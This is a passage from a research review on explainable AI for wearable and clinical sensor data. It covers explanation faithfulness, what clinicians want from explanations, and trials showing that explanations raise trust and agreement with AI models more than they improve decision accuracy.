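They first trained a classifier on the recordings and used integrated gradients and SHAP to find the sensors and moments that most influenced its predictions. A large language model, Qwen 3.5, received a list of these and wrote a reasoning graph for each recording. For example, "periodic arm acceleration" might support "rhythmic arm swings", which in turn supports "walking". Each claim has a "based on" link to the claims that support it. Finally, they trained adapters that let a 4-billion-parameter model, Gemma 4, produce the graph and the activity from the sensor data alone.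 The finished system does not run the classifier or the attribution methods when it answers.

The finished system averaged 84.4% accuracy across seven datasets, compared with 81.1% for the best specialist model and 54.7% for a fine-tuned OpenTSLM. Five experts rated its explanations 4.15 out of 5 on how well the sensor data supported the cited evidence. The links also let a reader reject one observation and see which later claims depended on it.

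But this training teaches Gemma to cite the evidence a different model used, which doesn't make the citations faithful to Gemma. Suppose the classifier recognises walking from the arms. Gemma may learn to recognise it from the legs and still write about the arms, because the training explanations for walking usually mention them. The two models don't always work alike. On one dataset, MHEALTH, the classifier was right 72.1% of the time and Gemma 98.2%, so they gave different answers for at least a quarter of the recordings.

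A model can learn to give good answers and sensible conclusions while citing evidence chosen at random. In an ablation, Rastogi and colleagues randomly shuffled the attribution scores before Qwen wrote the training explanations, and Gemma's accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 82.2%. Agreement with the reference explanations fell from 21.5% to 8.7% for observations, but only from 76.1% to 73.6% for the overall conclusion.

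Good attribution seems to make the explanations better to read. In a blind comparison with a version trained without attribution, five annotators preferred the attribution-based explanation in 82.4% of judgments. However, the observations in correct answers matched the reference only about 31% of the time on average across four language-model judges, compared with 89% for the conclusions. Some mismatches are harmless, since several sensors can provide evidence of the same activity. Rastogi and colleagues describe their matching score as a diagnostic tool, not an absolute verification of faithfulness.

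A perturbation test would be more direct. If the graph cites the arm sensor, a researcher could replace that sensor's data with data from a person sitting still and see whether Gemma still answers "walking".

### Signal parts that a clinician can name

Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, built their explanations on this kind of test. They split wristband data into parts with familiar names. Heart rate is split into an average level and beat-to-beat variability, and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, into a level, slow changes and quick responses. The parts can be recombined into the original signal, so the researchers can weaken one and give the rebuilt signal to a trained network (a classifier, not a language model) without retraining it.

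To explain a result, an optimizer gives each part a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and tries to minimise

*L* = (1/*d*) Σ_i *w_i* + 25 × max(0, |*M*(*x′*) − *M*(*x*)| − 0.01)

Here *d* is the number of parts, *M* is the network, *x* is the original signal and *x′* is the signal rebuilt from the weighted parts. Minimizing the first term removes as much of the signal as possible. The second term adds a penalty if the output changes by more than 0.01. The explanation consists of the parts whose weights stay above zero.

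The researchers tried this on 14 people who were either lying down or stepping, and on 61 epileptic seizures in 37 patients. Removing the parts that the method called unimportant changed 0.2% of the classifications in the first task and none in the second. Such small changes were to be expected, because the optimizer had already chosen weights that kept the output almost the same. Removing the important parts is the harder test. For lying and stepping, removing the most important part reduced the network's accuracy to chance. For seizures, removing the most important part changed only 9.7% of the classifications, and removing the top six changed 38.2%, which suggests that the network combines several signs.

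The explanations can help a clinician recognise a false alarm. In one example, the network reported a seizure when there was none. The method highlighted heart rate and movement as important, and the recording shows the pulse rising from 95 to 112 beats a minute along with two bursts of movement. A patient getting out of bed could produce the same pattern. The method also showed that skin temperature had some influence on seizure detection, although temperature is not an established sign of a seizure. Kuschel and colleagues suspect a confounder, possibly blankets over the patients' wrists.

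These named parts still leave out detail. "Activity" doesn't separate the rhythmic shaking of a seizure from other movement, and the researchers suggest splitting it further. Clinicians also can't see how the network combines the parts. The researchers built a linear model that adds up the parts with fixed weights, so that a clinician could follow the whole calculation. It was right 81.1% of the time on lying and stepping, compared with 99.0% for the network, and 63.6% of the time on seizures, compared with 87.8%. But the linear model received only the average of each part over 30 or 60 seconds, so better measurements might recover some of the lost accuracy.

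## What do clinicians want from an explanation of sensor data?

Developers who link each reason to a measurement assume that clinicians want to trace reasons back to measurements, but few researchers have asked them. *Human-Centered AI in Sleep Health Management* (Dai, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found 34 studies of how people respond to AI for sleep. Eleven were about generative AI, and in seven of those the only participants were experts who checked the accuracy of the model's text. The four main studies that asked clinicians what they wanted had 5 to 20 participants each, and none was about ECGs.

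### From a diagnosis to a list of questions

*From Classification to Clinical Insights* (Englhardt, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to detect depression with language models. The researchers gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 tables of 28 days of phone and watch data from students at one university, including sleep, steps, phone calls and time at home. The models had to separate students with high scores on a short depression and anxiety questionnaire from students who scored zero. The researchers left out everyone in between, which made the task easier than real screening.

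PaLM 2 had the highest accuracy, 61.1%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 reached 57.8%. There were only 90 test cases, and PaLM 2 got 55 right, two more than the best conventional model. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added the official diagnostic criteria for depression to it, GPT-4 classified 89 of the 90 cases as depressed.

GPT-4 was better at describing the data. Volunteers checked its statements against the tables and plots, and about 75% of its responses contained no numerical errors. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, so the clinicians' comments on the descriptions are now the more useful part of the study.

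Eight mental-health professionals took part, six with doctorates in clinical psychology and two with master's degrees. In one-hour video interviews, they imagined receiving a month of tracking data before meeting a new patient. They first looked at 16 plots of one person's data, then watched GPT-4 describe the data live and asked it follow-up questions.

The clinicians liked it when GPT-4 tied a concern to a specific date, such as a night with very little sleep, because they could ask the patient what had happened. One wanted the model to rank its questions by priority. They did not want it to apply diagnostic labels. One thought it would do less harm by suggesting questions for the therapist than by offering conclusions. Most saw the greatest value in exploring the data with the patient, for example to look for triggers of panic attacks or early signs that a treatment was working.

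The clinicians disagreed about whether the model should help write clinical notes, and some worried about relying on it. One clinician could imagine reading GPT-4's answer in a hurry before an appointment and accepting it without studying the data herself. Another thought that a model focused on symptoms could miss causes such as family conflict.

Englhardt and colleagues concluded that language models could help clinicians more by making sense of the data than by classifying it. The models' low accuracy supports the conclusion that they are less useful as classifiers. The interviews are weaker evidence that they help make sense of the data, because the prompt had told GPT-4 to look for points that "could spark fruitful conversation with a mental health professional". The clinicians found the output good for starting conversations, but it had been written for that purpose. They also didn't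 know how often GPT-4 misquoted the data. They often caught its errors in the interviews, but the researchers doubt that a therapist could do this while also paying attention to a patient.

### Summaries of a year of data

*Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues, 2026) compared charts with and without a language model's summaries. The 16 participants worked in cardiac rehabilitation and exercise counselling. Each reviewed six invented patients, with a year of synthetic data on activity, sitting time, blood pressure and sleep, and revised an exercise plan after each one. For three of the patients, the charts came with bullet-point summaries. At the end, all participants spent about 15 minutes asking a chatbot questions about the data and having it draw charts.

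Fifteen of the 16 found the summaries valuable. Many read the summary first and then used the charts to confirm it. Several mentioned time pressure, and one said consultations last only 20 minutes.

The questionnaires showed much smaller benefits. Average workload was 24.5 with summaries and 27.4 without, and usability was 90.6 against 85.9 out of 100. Neither difference was statistically significant. Confidence in the finished plan was about the same, at 4.38 against 4.27 out of 5. The study was small and had no strict time limits, so it could have missed a real time saving.

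One participant wanted to click on a statement in the summary and see the data behind it. Another wanted to choose what the summary covered, such as a patient's inactive days. A third asked for a label saying that AI had written the text and might have made mistakes.

A fourth noticed that a summary had assigned a stage of high blood pressure to someone whose readings were below the cut-off. The researchers compared the averages and ranges in the summaries with the data and found that the averages were off by a mean of only 4%. This check might not have caught the wrong stage, because a summary can report a blood pressure correctly and still put it in the wrong category.

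### How much do clinicians want to know about the algorithm?

*Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025) is an interview study of 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland (13 neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists). Closed-loop devices read brain signals and automatically adjust the electrical stimulation they deliver, for example to treat epilepsy. The interviews averaged 34 minutes, and the researchers did not show the clinicians a working system.

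| What the clinicians said | Number out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Their strongest concerns were about the output, including its safety and benefit to patients | 11 |
| They saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm | 9 |
| Charts and statistics would help them understand the training data | 9 |
| The device needs clear safety limits | 7 |
| They doubted that training data cover the full range of patients' symptoms | 4 |
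| They wanted access to the raw data | 3 |
| They worried about noise in the signal | 3 |
| They were interested in formal explanation tools, such as rankings of important features | 3 |

These numbers show how many people raised each point, and others might have agreed if asked. The rows also aren't fully comparable, because the interviewer prompted the clinicians to discuss the interface's design, but the three who wanted formal explanation tools brought them up unprompted.

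One interviewee's story suggests that such tools can be useful even to people who don't ask for them. A hormone level turned out to be important to an algorithm's prediction, and the data scientist liked the result. The clinician recognised it as nonsense, because the hormone level merely identified very sick patients who were taking a certain drug. The clinician could object only because the algorithm's important features were visible.

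Feature rankings were much more popular in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025). Its five participants were psychologists who screen applicants for a Danish online clinic. The model was a small neural network, not a language model, and it used questionnaires rather than sensor data to suggest one of four treatments. The screen showed the probability of each treatment as a shape that was wider when the model was less certain. Below that, it listed the answers and scores that counted for and against the suggestion.

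The psychologists tried the system on four invented patients. One case was difficult because the patient's total scores were all low. The explanation showed that this patient had answered "yes" to having a phobia, which several psychologists were surprised to have missed. This is the clearest example in these studies of an explanation giving clinicians a relevant fact.

The psychologists may have responded differently from the neurologists because they used a working system whose explanations relied on familiar questionnaire scores. The neurologists had to imagine a system, and brain signals are hard to interpret even without AI. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) also found that familiar measurements mattered. The researchers showed 16 HIV-care staff a mock-up that predicted treatment failure from health records and explained its predictions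 with LIME. The staff interpreted the predictions using clinical indicators they already knew. They also wanted information about patients' social circumstances and guidance on what to do next. The researchers think the graphs may have lowered the explainability ratings by numbering patients' visits instead of dating them.

### Which requests recur?

Clinicians' most consistent request was to be able to trace an explanation back to its evidence. The therapists wanted dates, a cardiac professional wanted links to the charts, and some neurologists wanted the raw signal. The Danish psychologists wanted the patient's own words, because what applicants write often changes the meaning of their scores. Systems like those in the previous section, which store the measurements behind each statement, could meet most of these requests.

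Clinicians also wanted evidence that a system works for patients like theirs, which even a good explanation of one patient's result can't provide. Four of the neurotechnology clinicians doubted that training data could cover the full variety of symptoms in a disorder such as Parkinson's disease. The Danish psychologists liked what they saw of the model but wanted data on its accuracy before using it.

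Clinicians also often wanted brief explanations. The cardiac professionals used summaries as a quick overview, and one psychologist expected to look only at the probability plot when a case was clear. In the neurotechnology interviews, clinicians asked for enough information to use a system safely, but no unnecessary detail.

Clinicians raised data quality less often than one might expect. Three neurotechnology clinicians mentioned noise, but none of the studies reports a clinician asking how many hours the patient had worn the device. This is only weak evidence that wear time doesn't matter to them. Pakianathan and colleagues used synthetic data, which they say can't fully reproduce the noise and gaps in real records, so their participants had less reason to ask about missing nights. A summary should probably still report wear time.

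None of the studies reports a clinician asking for the model to give reasons only when it disagrees with them, though designers sometimes propose this. Two of the Danish psychologists made the most similar comment, saying they would look more closely when the model was uncertain or the case was not clear-cut.

Suppose a clinician and a model each classify 100 recordings as normal or abnormal. Each gets 10 wrong, including 4 that both get wrong, so they disagree about 12. If the model explains its answer only when they disagree, the clinician reads 12 explanations instead of 100. But she never sees the model's reasons for the 4 recordings that both got wrong, and she has to record her own answer first, which takes time. Giving reasons only when the model is uncertain avoids that step but misses the cases in which the model is confident and wrong.

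### Where clinicians disagree

The cardiac professionals disagreed about using AI to find correlations. One wanted the summary to point out, for example, that a patient's blood pressure was worse in a week with less exercise. Another trusted AI with averages but would probably not ask it for correlations. That caution seems right, because a link between exercise and blood pressure over a few weeks may be coincidence.

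They also disagreed about raw data. One of the neurotechnology clinicians wanted immediate, unrestricted access to it. One participant in the cardiac study would consider not reviewing it at all when a chatbot was available, but also worried that AI would make sports scientists lazier.

The therapists preferred questions to conclusions, but the Danish psychologists would accept a conclusion in clear cases, which they thought the model could send straight to an interview. One was comfortable with this as long as the model never rejected anyone. The difference probably comes from their work, since a therapist has months to explore a question with a patient, while a screener has to decide on each application quickly.

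A harder conflict is that the neurotechnology clinicians were more likely to trust a system that matched their own reasoning or gut feeling, but a model that always agrees with its user can't correct the user's mistakes. One psychologist in Kelly and colleagues' study reported trusting the model more because it agreed, then added that both of them might be wrong. The model's most helpful contribution in that study was an answer the psychologists had overlooked.

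### Are explanations the main barrier?

The American Medical Association (AMA, 2026) surveyed 2,222 physicians in six countries about data from consumer wearables. Only 3% had never reviewed such data, but no more than 6% in any country said they had integrated it into their clinical workflow.

The survey asked what evidence would most increase physicians' confidence in a wearable's accuracy. Among those who had not integrated the data, 57% ranked trials and peer-reviewed studies first, and 4% chose algorithmic transparency. Among the 85 who had, the figures were 60% and zero. These results don't show that physicians have no use for explanations, because the question was about a device's accuracy, and the AMA uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean access to validation data and methods, not reasons for an individual patient's result. The published figures also cover only first choices, so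 an option that many physicians ranked second would not show up.

Workflow is a major obstacle to physicians' use of wearable data. In *Physicians' wearable data use hampered by reimbursement, workflow barriers* (Olsen, 2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, says of the data that "we don't have a way to get it into clinical workflow". A US neurologist said in the survey that finding and interpreting the data during an appointment takes valuable time. Even an excellent explanation doesn't solve this workflow problem if it is in a patient's phone app.

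The evidence on whether payment leads physicians to review more wearable data is mixed. Physicians who used a payment scheme for digital monitoring reviewed wearable data more often than those who didn't. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), users averaged between 2.9 and 3.5, depending on the country, and non-users averaged 2.3 or 2.4. But physicians who already review a lot of data have more reason to join a scheme, so the schemes may not have caused the difference.

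Other survey results suggest that payment is not enough to get physicians to integrate the data. France has payment schemes but the lowest integration rate, at 1%. Of its physicians, 53% were very or extremely concerned about legal liability. The United States has the highest rate, at 6%, but no dedicated payment for reviewing consumer wearable data. Physicians who had integrated the data rated the influence of payment on their decisions almost the same as those who had not (2.4 versus 2.3 out of 5).

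The two groups differed much more in how feasible they found it to interpret the data for clinical decisions during a visit (3.7 against 2.5) and to discuss it with patients (4.0 against 2.8). Better explanations might help with both. However, 11% of cardiologists had integrated wearable data, compared with 2% of primary care physicians, so specialist training may explain some of this difference. The survey suggests that explanations are worth improving, but most physicians would also need the data before the visit and evidence that it is accurate.

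Physicians put similar weight on evidence when asked about AI in general. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88% of US physicians said validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted body was important for adopting AI tools. Clear liability rules ranked highest among regulatory actions that would increase their trust.

### Why preferences don't show that an explanation helps

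Clinicians are the best judges of whether they understand an explanation and whether it fits into a 20-minute appointment, but they are much less able to judge whether it improves their decisions. Suppose a clinician reads 50 summaries, of which 10 contain an error, and catches 4 of the errors. She concludes that she reads carefully, because she remembers the 4 she caught and never noticed the other 6.

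Almost everyone in Pakianathan and colleagues' study valued the summaries, but the study didn't measure whether the summaries led to better exercise plans. Participants who trusted a summary more also tended to be more confident in their plan (a correlation of 0.46). The researchers suggest that these participants relied on the summaries more. That may be true, but the study didn't measure how closely the plans followed the summaries. The correlation could also arise because some people tend to give high ratings for everything. A convincing summary could raise both trust and confidence even if it contained a serious error.

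The participants may also have been unusually open to AI. The cardiac professionals were 31 years old on average, and most already used generative AI for some of their work. Four of the five Danish psychologists were experimenting with it in their private lives. Clinicians who distrust AI might ask for different explanations or refuse to use the system at all.

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to measure whether clinicians make correct decisions more often with it than without it. Controlled experiments on clinical decisions are designed to measure this, unlike the interview studies.

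## Do explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

Researchers can test whether explanations help by having clinicians judge cases under three conditions: without AI, with the model's answer alone, and with the answer plus an explanation. The second condition is essential for separating the effect of the explanation from that of the answer. As in any test of reliance, the cases must also include some that the model gets wrong.

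### More trust, same number of right decisions

In this invented example, cardiologists decide whether each of 100 single-lead watch ECGs shows atrial fibrillation. The researchers chose 50 recordings that the model reads correctly and 50 that it reads wrongly.

| | No AI | Answer alone | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right (of 50) | – | 35 | 40 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong (of 50) | – | 15 | 20 |
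| Correct decisions (of 100) | 65 | 70 | 70 |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | – | 3.1 | 3.8 |

The explanation persuades the cardiologists to accept five more right answers and five more wrong ones. Trust rises, but they are no better at telling the right answers from the wrong ones. For a yes-or-no decision, the change in accuracy is

change = *p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*

Here *p* is the share of cases the model gets right, *a* is the rise in agreement with the model when it is right, and *b* is the rise when it is wrong. In the example, *a* and *b* are both 10 percentage points and *p* is 0.5, so accuracy does not change. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same explanation would raise accuracy by 8 percentage points. Simply telling the cardiologists to believe the model more often could raise accuracy by the same amount.

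If all the advice were correct, the gain would be the full 10 points. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an experiment that used only cases in which the advice was correct, and it acknowledges that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications.

### Heat maps and look-alike images

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the largest of these experiments. Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read short cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. About half of them received a heat map with the model's answer. In some cases, the researchers deliberately used a biased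 model.

Two smaller studies added explanations in stages. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, reports the other, in which nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician estimated fetal age from ultrasound. The explanations in this second study were heat maps and parts of earlier scans that the model rated as similar.

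| Participants | No AI | Answer alone | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 hospital clinicians, standard model | 73.0% correct | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| 457 hospital clinicians, biased model | 73.0% correct | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% correct | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 10 ultrasound clinicians | 23.5 days' error | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

In every row of the table, the model's answer changed performance more than the explanation did. The biased model lowered the hospital clinicians' performance by about 11 points, and heat maps recovered only about 2 of those points. The recovery was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heat maps may help a little, but they did not protect clinicians from a bad model. Explanations also gave no statistically significant extra benefit to the neurosurgeons or the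 ultrasound clinicians.

The effect of explanations also varied widely between people. One participant in Nicolson and colleagues' study agreed with the model's estimates 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, while another went from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, though a study of ten people could easily miss such a link. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved more.

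### Is text more misleading than a heat map?

Written explanations will probably do more harm than heat maps. A heat map marks a region and leaves the doctor to decide what is there, whereas a sentence such as "ST elevation in leads II, III and aVF" states the finding, and a doctor who is unsure about the trace may then read it that way. Text can also convey more certainty than a heat map can.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, calls it plausible that fluent, confident language worsens this bias, but says the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

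*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that used chest X-rays rather than sensor data. In it, 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 X-rays. All had training in reading X-rays, but the researchers did not set out to recruit specialist radiologists. For each image, the model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participants said whether it was present. They saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written reason and 20 with both. The researchers chose images so that the suggestion was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists also rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

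When the suggestion was wrong, participants were correct 6.2 percentage points less often with text alone than with a heat map alone, and 7.3 points less often than with both. But when the suggestion was right and the explanation was poor, they were correct 6.6 points more often with text than with a heat map. Participants agreed with the model 67.3% of the time when they had text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Text seems to have made them more likely to agree with the model, whether or not it was right. Across all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, much as in the watch example.

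Most worryingly, when the model's suggestion was wrong but radiologists rated its written reason as relatively accurate, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the model than when they had no explanation. Checking that every cited finding is in the image would not remove this danger, because true findings can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

Combining text with a heat map worked better than either alone when the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the answer. In those cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. When they did not match, accuracy was 3.9 points lower, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

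A designer who followed the participants' preferences would have made the wrong choice. Participants liked text best and heat maps least. On average, they believed the heat-map model was 17% less accurate than the text model, although the researchers had given all the models the same accuracy. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) reports a similar preference among medical students and members of the public. They trusted one attribution method more than SHAP, but when the researchers accounted for format, the only clear advantage was for that method's text over a SHAP chart.

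Kayser and colleagues provide good evidence that written explanations can mislead more than visual ones, but the effects are modest, and several barely reached statistical significance. The written explanations came from a small model trained on radiology reports. A modern chatbot would probably write more fluently and make different mistakes.

### GPT-4's reasons and 101 radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. The researchers randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The other three received GPT-4's answers, with its mistakes left in. Of these, one group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of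 five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, and the third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's top diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
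| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges separate cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct from those where it contained errors. Only step-by-step explanations produced a significant gain over no AI. Radiologists who received them also did 7.2 points better than those who received the diagnosis with little or no explanation, though the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2.

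Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The last column supports this only when those reasons are compared with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons (30%) as with little or no explanation (25% to 31%). The reasons apparently persuaded them to accept more correct diagnoses, which is useful but different from catching errors. They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasons contained errors (94.0%) than when they were correct (90.8%). This small difference may mean nothing, because the figures come from different cases, but it hardly suggests that the radiologists were checking each step.

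Part of the gain came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its accuracy from 75% to 80%, or one more case out of 20. When the researchers kept only cases in which the three kinds of output were all correct or all incorrect, clinicians' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with little or no explanation, and the reasons no longer had a significant effect. Judging by the percentages, probably only eight cases remained, so this comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. In a regression that used all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct, clinicians were still more accurate with step-by-step reasons.

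Written reasons may help radiologists use a model that is usually right, but this trial doesn't show that they help when the model is wrong. GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials with a similar pattern, in which physicians working with a language model did not automatically outperform the model alone.

### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

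Many clinical chatbots now quote guidelines and textbooks to support their answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system, CORA, which used the open model Llama-4 Scout. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

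With CORA's advice, participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But the effect of the advice depended heavily on what they thought of CORA's citations.

| Situation | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician first wrong: switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
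| CORA wrong, physician first right: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Checking the citations was sensible. CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the physicians rating a question found a supportive citation, and 65.8% of the others. But when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

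These numbers do not prove that citations caused the mistakes. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so someone who found the answer convincing may have rated its citations generously. The study also had no group that saw the answer without citations, and the physicians might have corrected some errors just by thinking again. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge these problems and propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

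The same risk could apply to an ECG system such as CARE-ECG, which cites medical rules rather than the patient's heartbeats. A genuine textbook passage on ST elevation could make a doctor more confident in a report of ST elevation when the recording shows none.

### Deliberate errors in a language model's advice

Training doctors to question AI does not fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

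Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three cases with errors, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the loss may have been larger among those who did. But no group received the wrong diagnosis without an explanation, so the trial can't separate the effect of the wrong diagnosis from the effect of the explanation.

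An older study by Umerenkov and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, examined the effect of explanations more directly. Physicians agreed more with the diagnoses they were shown when these came with explanations, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors.

A warning about reliability may help clinicians more than a longer justification. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with errors planted in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light could miss an error if all the models make the same mistake. This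 is a concern for ECGs because two leading models have reported ST elevation in the same normal recording.

Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions came without explanations, so an answer alone can mislead even an expert.

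The effect of experience is less clear for explanations. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study by Gaube and colleagues in which explained advice helped physicians who were not specialists in reading X-rays but did not significantly improve specialists' performance. Spitzer and colleagues found that explanations had broadly similar effects on radiologists with more than 12 years' experience and those with less.

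### Trust, confidence and time

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed studies of how explanations affect trust. In their view, clinicians should trust AI enough to use it but still overrule its mistakes, so more trust is not always better. According to Kelly and colleagues' summary of the results, explanations can increase trust when they are clear, concise and clinically relevant. They can also leave trust unchanged, or reduce it when they are confusing, demanding or badly suited to the task.

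Trust ratings may largely reflect whether the clinician agrees with the model. In the study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised clinicians' trust by 17.5% compared with the AI's diagnosis alone. But trust averaged 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the diagnosis and 4.80 when they disagreed. Clinicians trusted the model about equally when told its confidence was low (6.96 on average) and when told it was high (6.95).

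In Nicolson and colleagues' study, explanations slightly increased the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5. Their trust in the model fell, but not significantly. Accuracy and reliance did not change significantly either. The researchers judged whether reliance was appropriate by whether the model or the clinician was more accurate on each scan. Appropriate reliance was 65.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them, but this difference was not significant either.

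Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are also an uncertain guide to how much it influences them. In a study of intensive-care prescribing, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) found no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions, according to Nicolson and colleagues. The ultrasound clinicians seemed more aware of when explanations helped, perhaps because they gave their opinions after using the explanations on 65 images.

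Explanations add little time per case, but the time adds up. Kayser and colleagues' participants took 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map and 42.8 with text, so text would add about 11 minutes to a session of 100 images. Nicolson and colleagues found no significant slowdown, though their measurements varied widely.

### What about ECGs and watches?

No published trial appears to have measured how a language model's explanation of wearable data changes clinicians' decisions. Even for hospital ECGs, there is very little evidence. Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman wrote in *From signal to bedside* (June 2026) that the effect of ECG explanations on clinical decisions "remains largely unexplored". They call for randomised studies that compare AI predictions alone with predictions plus explanations and measure how often clinicians overrule the AI's errors.

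Existing ECG studies mostly collect clinicians' opinions. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a usability study in which clinicians gave heat maps an average usefulness score of about 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a review, reports that such maps tend to reassure clinicians without changing how they manage patients. This reassurance could be harmful because ECG attribution maps can change considerably when developers retrain the same network.

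*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* presents a heartbeat classifier for connected medical devices and includes the study that comes closest to testing a language model's explanations of a wearable ECG. Twelve cardiologists read reports in which a language model put the classifier's SHAP scores into words. Eleven said the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The researchers did not measure whether the reports helped the cardiologists read heartbeats more accurately, and they describe the survey as formative feedback, not clinical validation.

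The system in *Interpretable Multimodal Zero-Shot ECG Diagnosis via Structured Clinical Knowledge Alignment* (Tang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) compares a 12-lead ECG with short statements for and against each diagnosis. For damage to the front wall of the heart, "loss of R waves V1–V4" supports the diagnosis and "normal R wave progression" counts against it. A cardiology doctor reviewed the statements before the system used them. Researchers could use this system to run a better test, by checking whether seeing a finding against the diagnosis helps doctors overrule a wrong answer. Tang and colleagues report that the system agrees with expert judgement better than the alternatives they tried, but this doesn't show that experts decide better when they use it.

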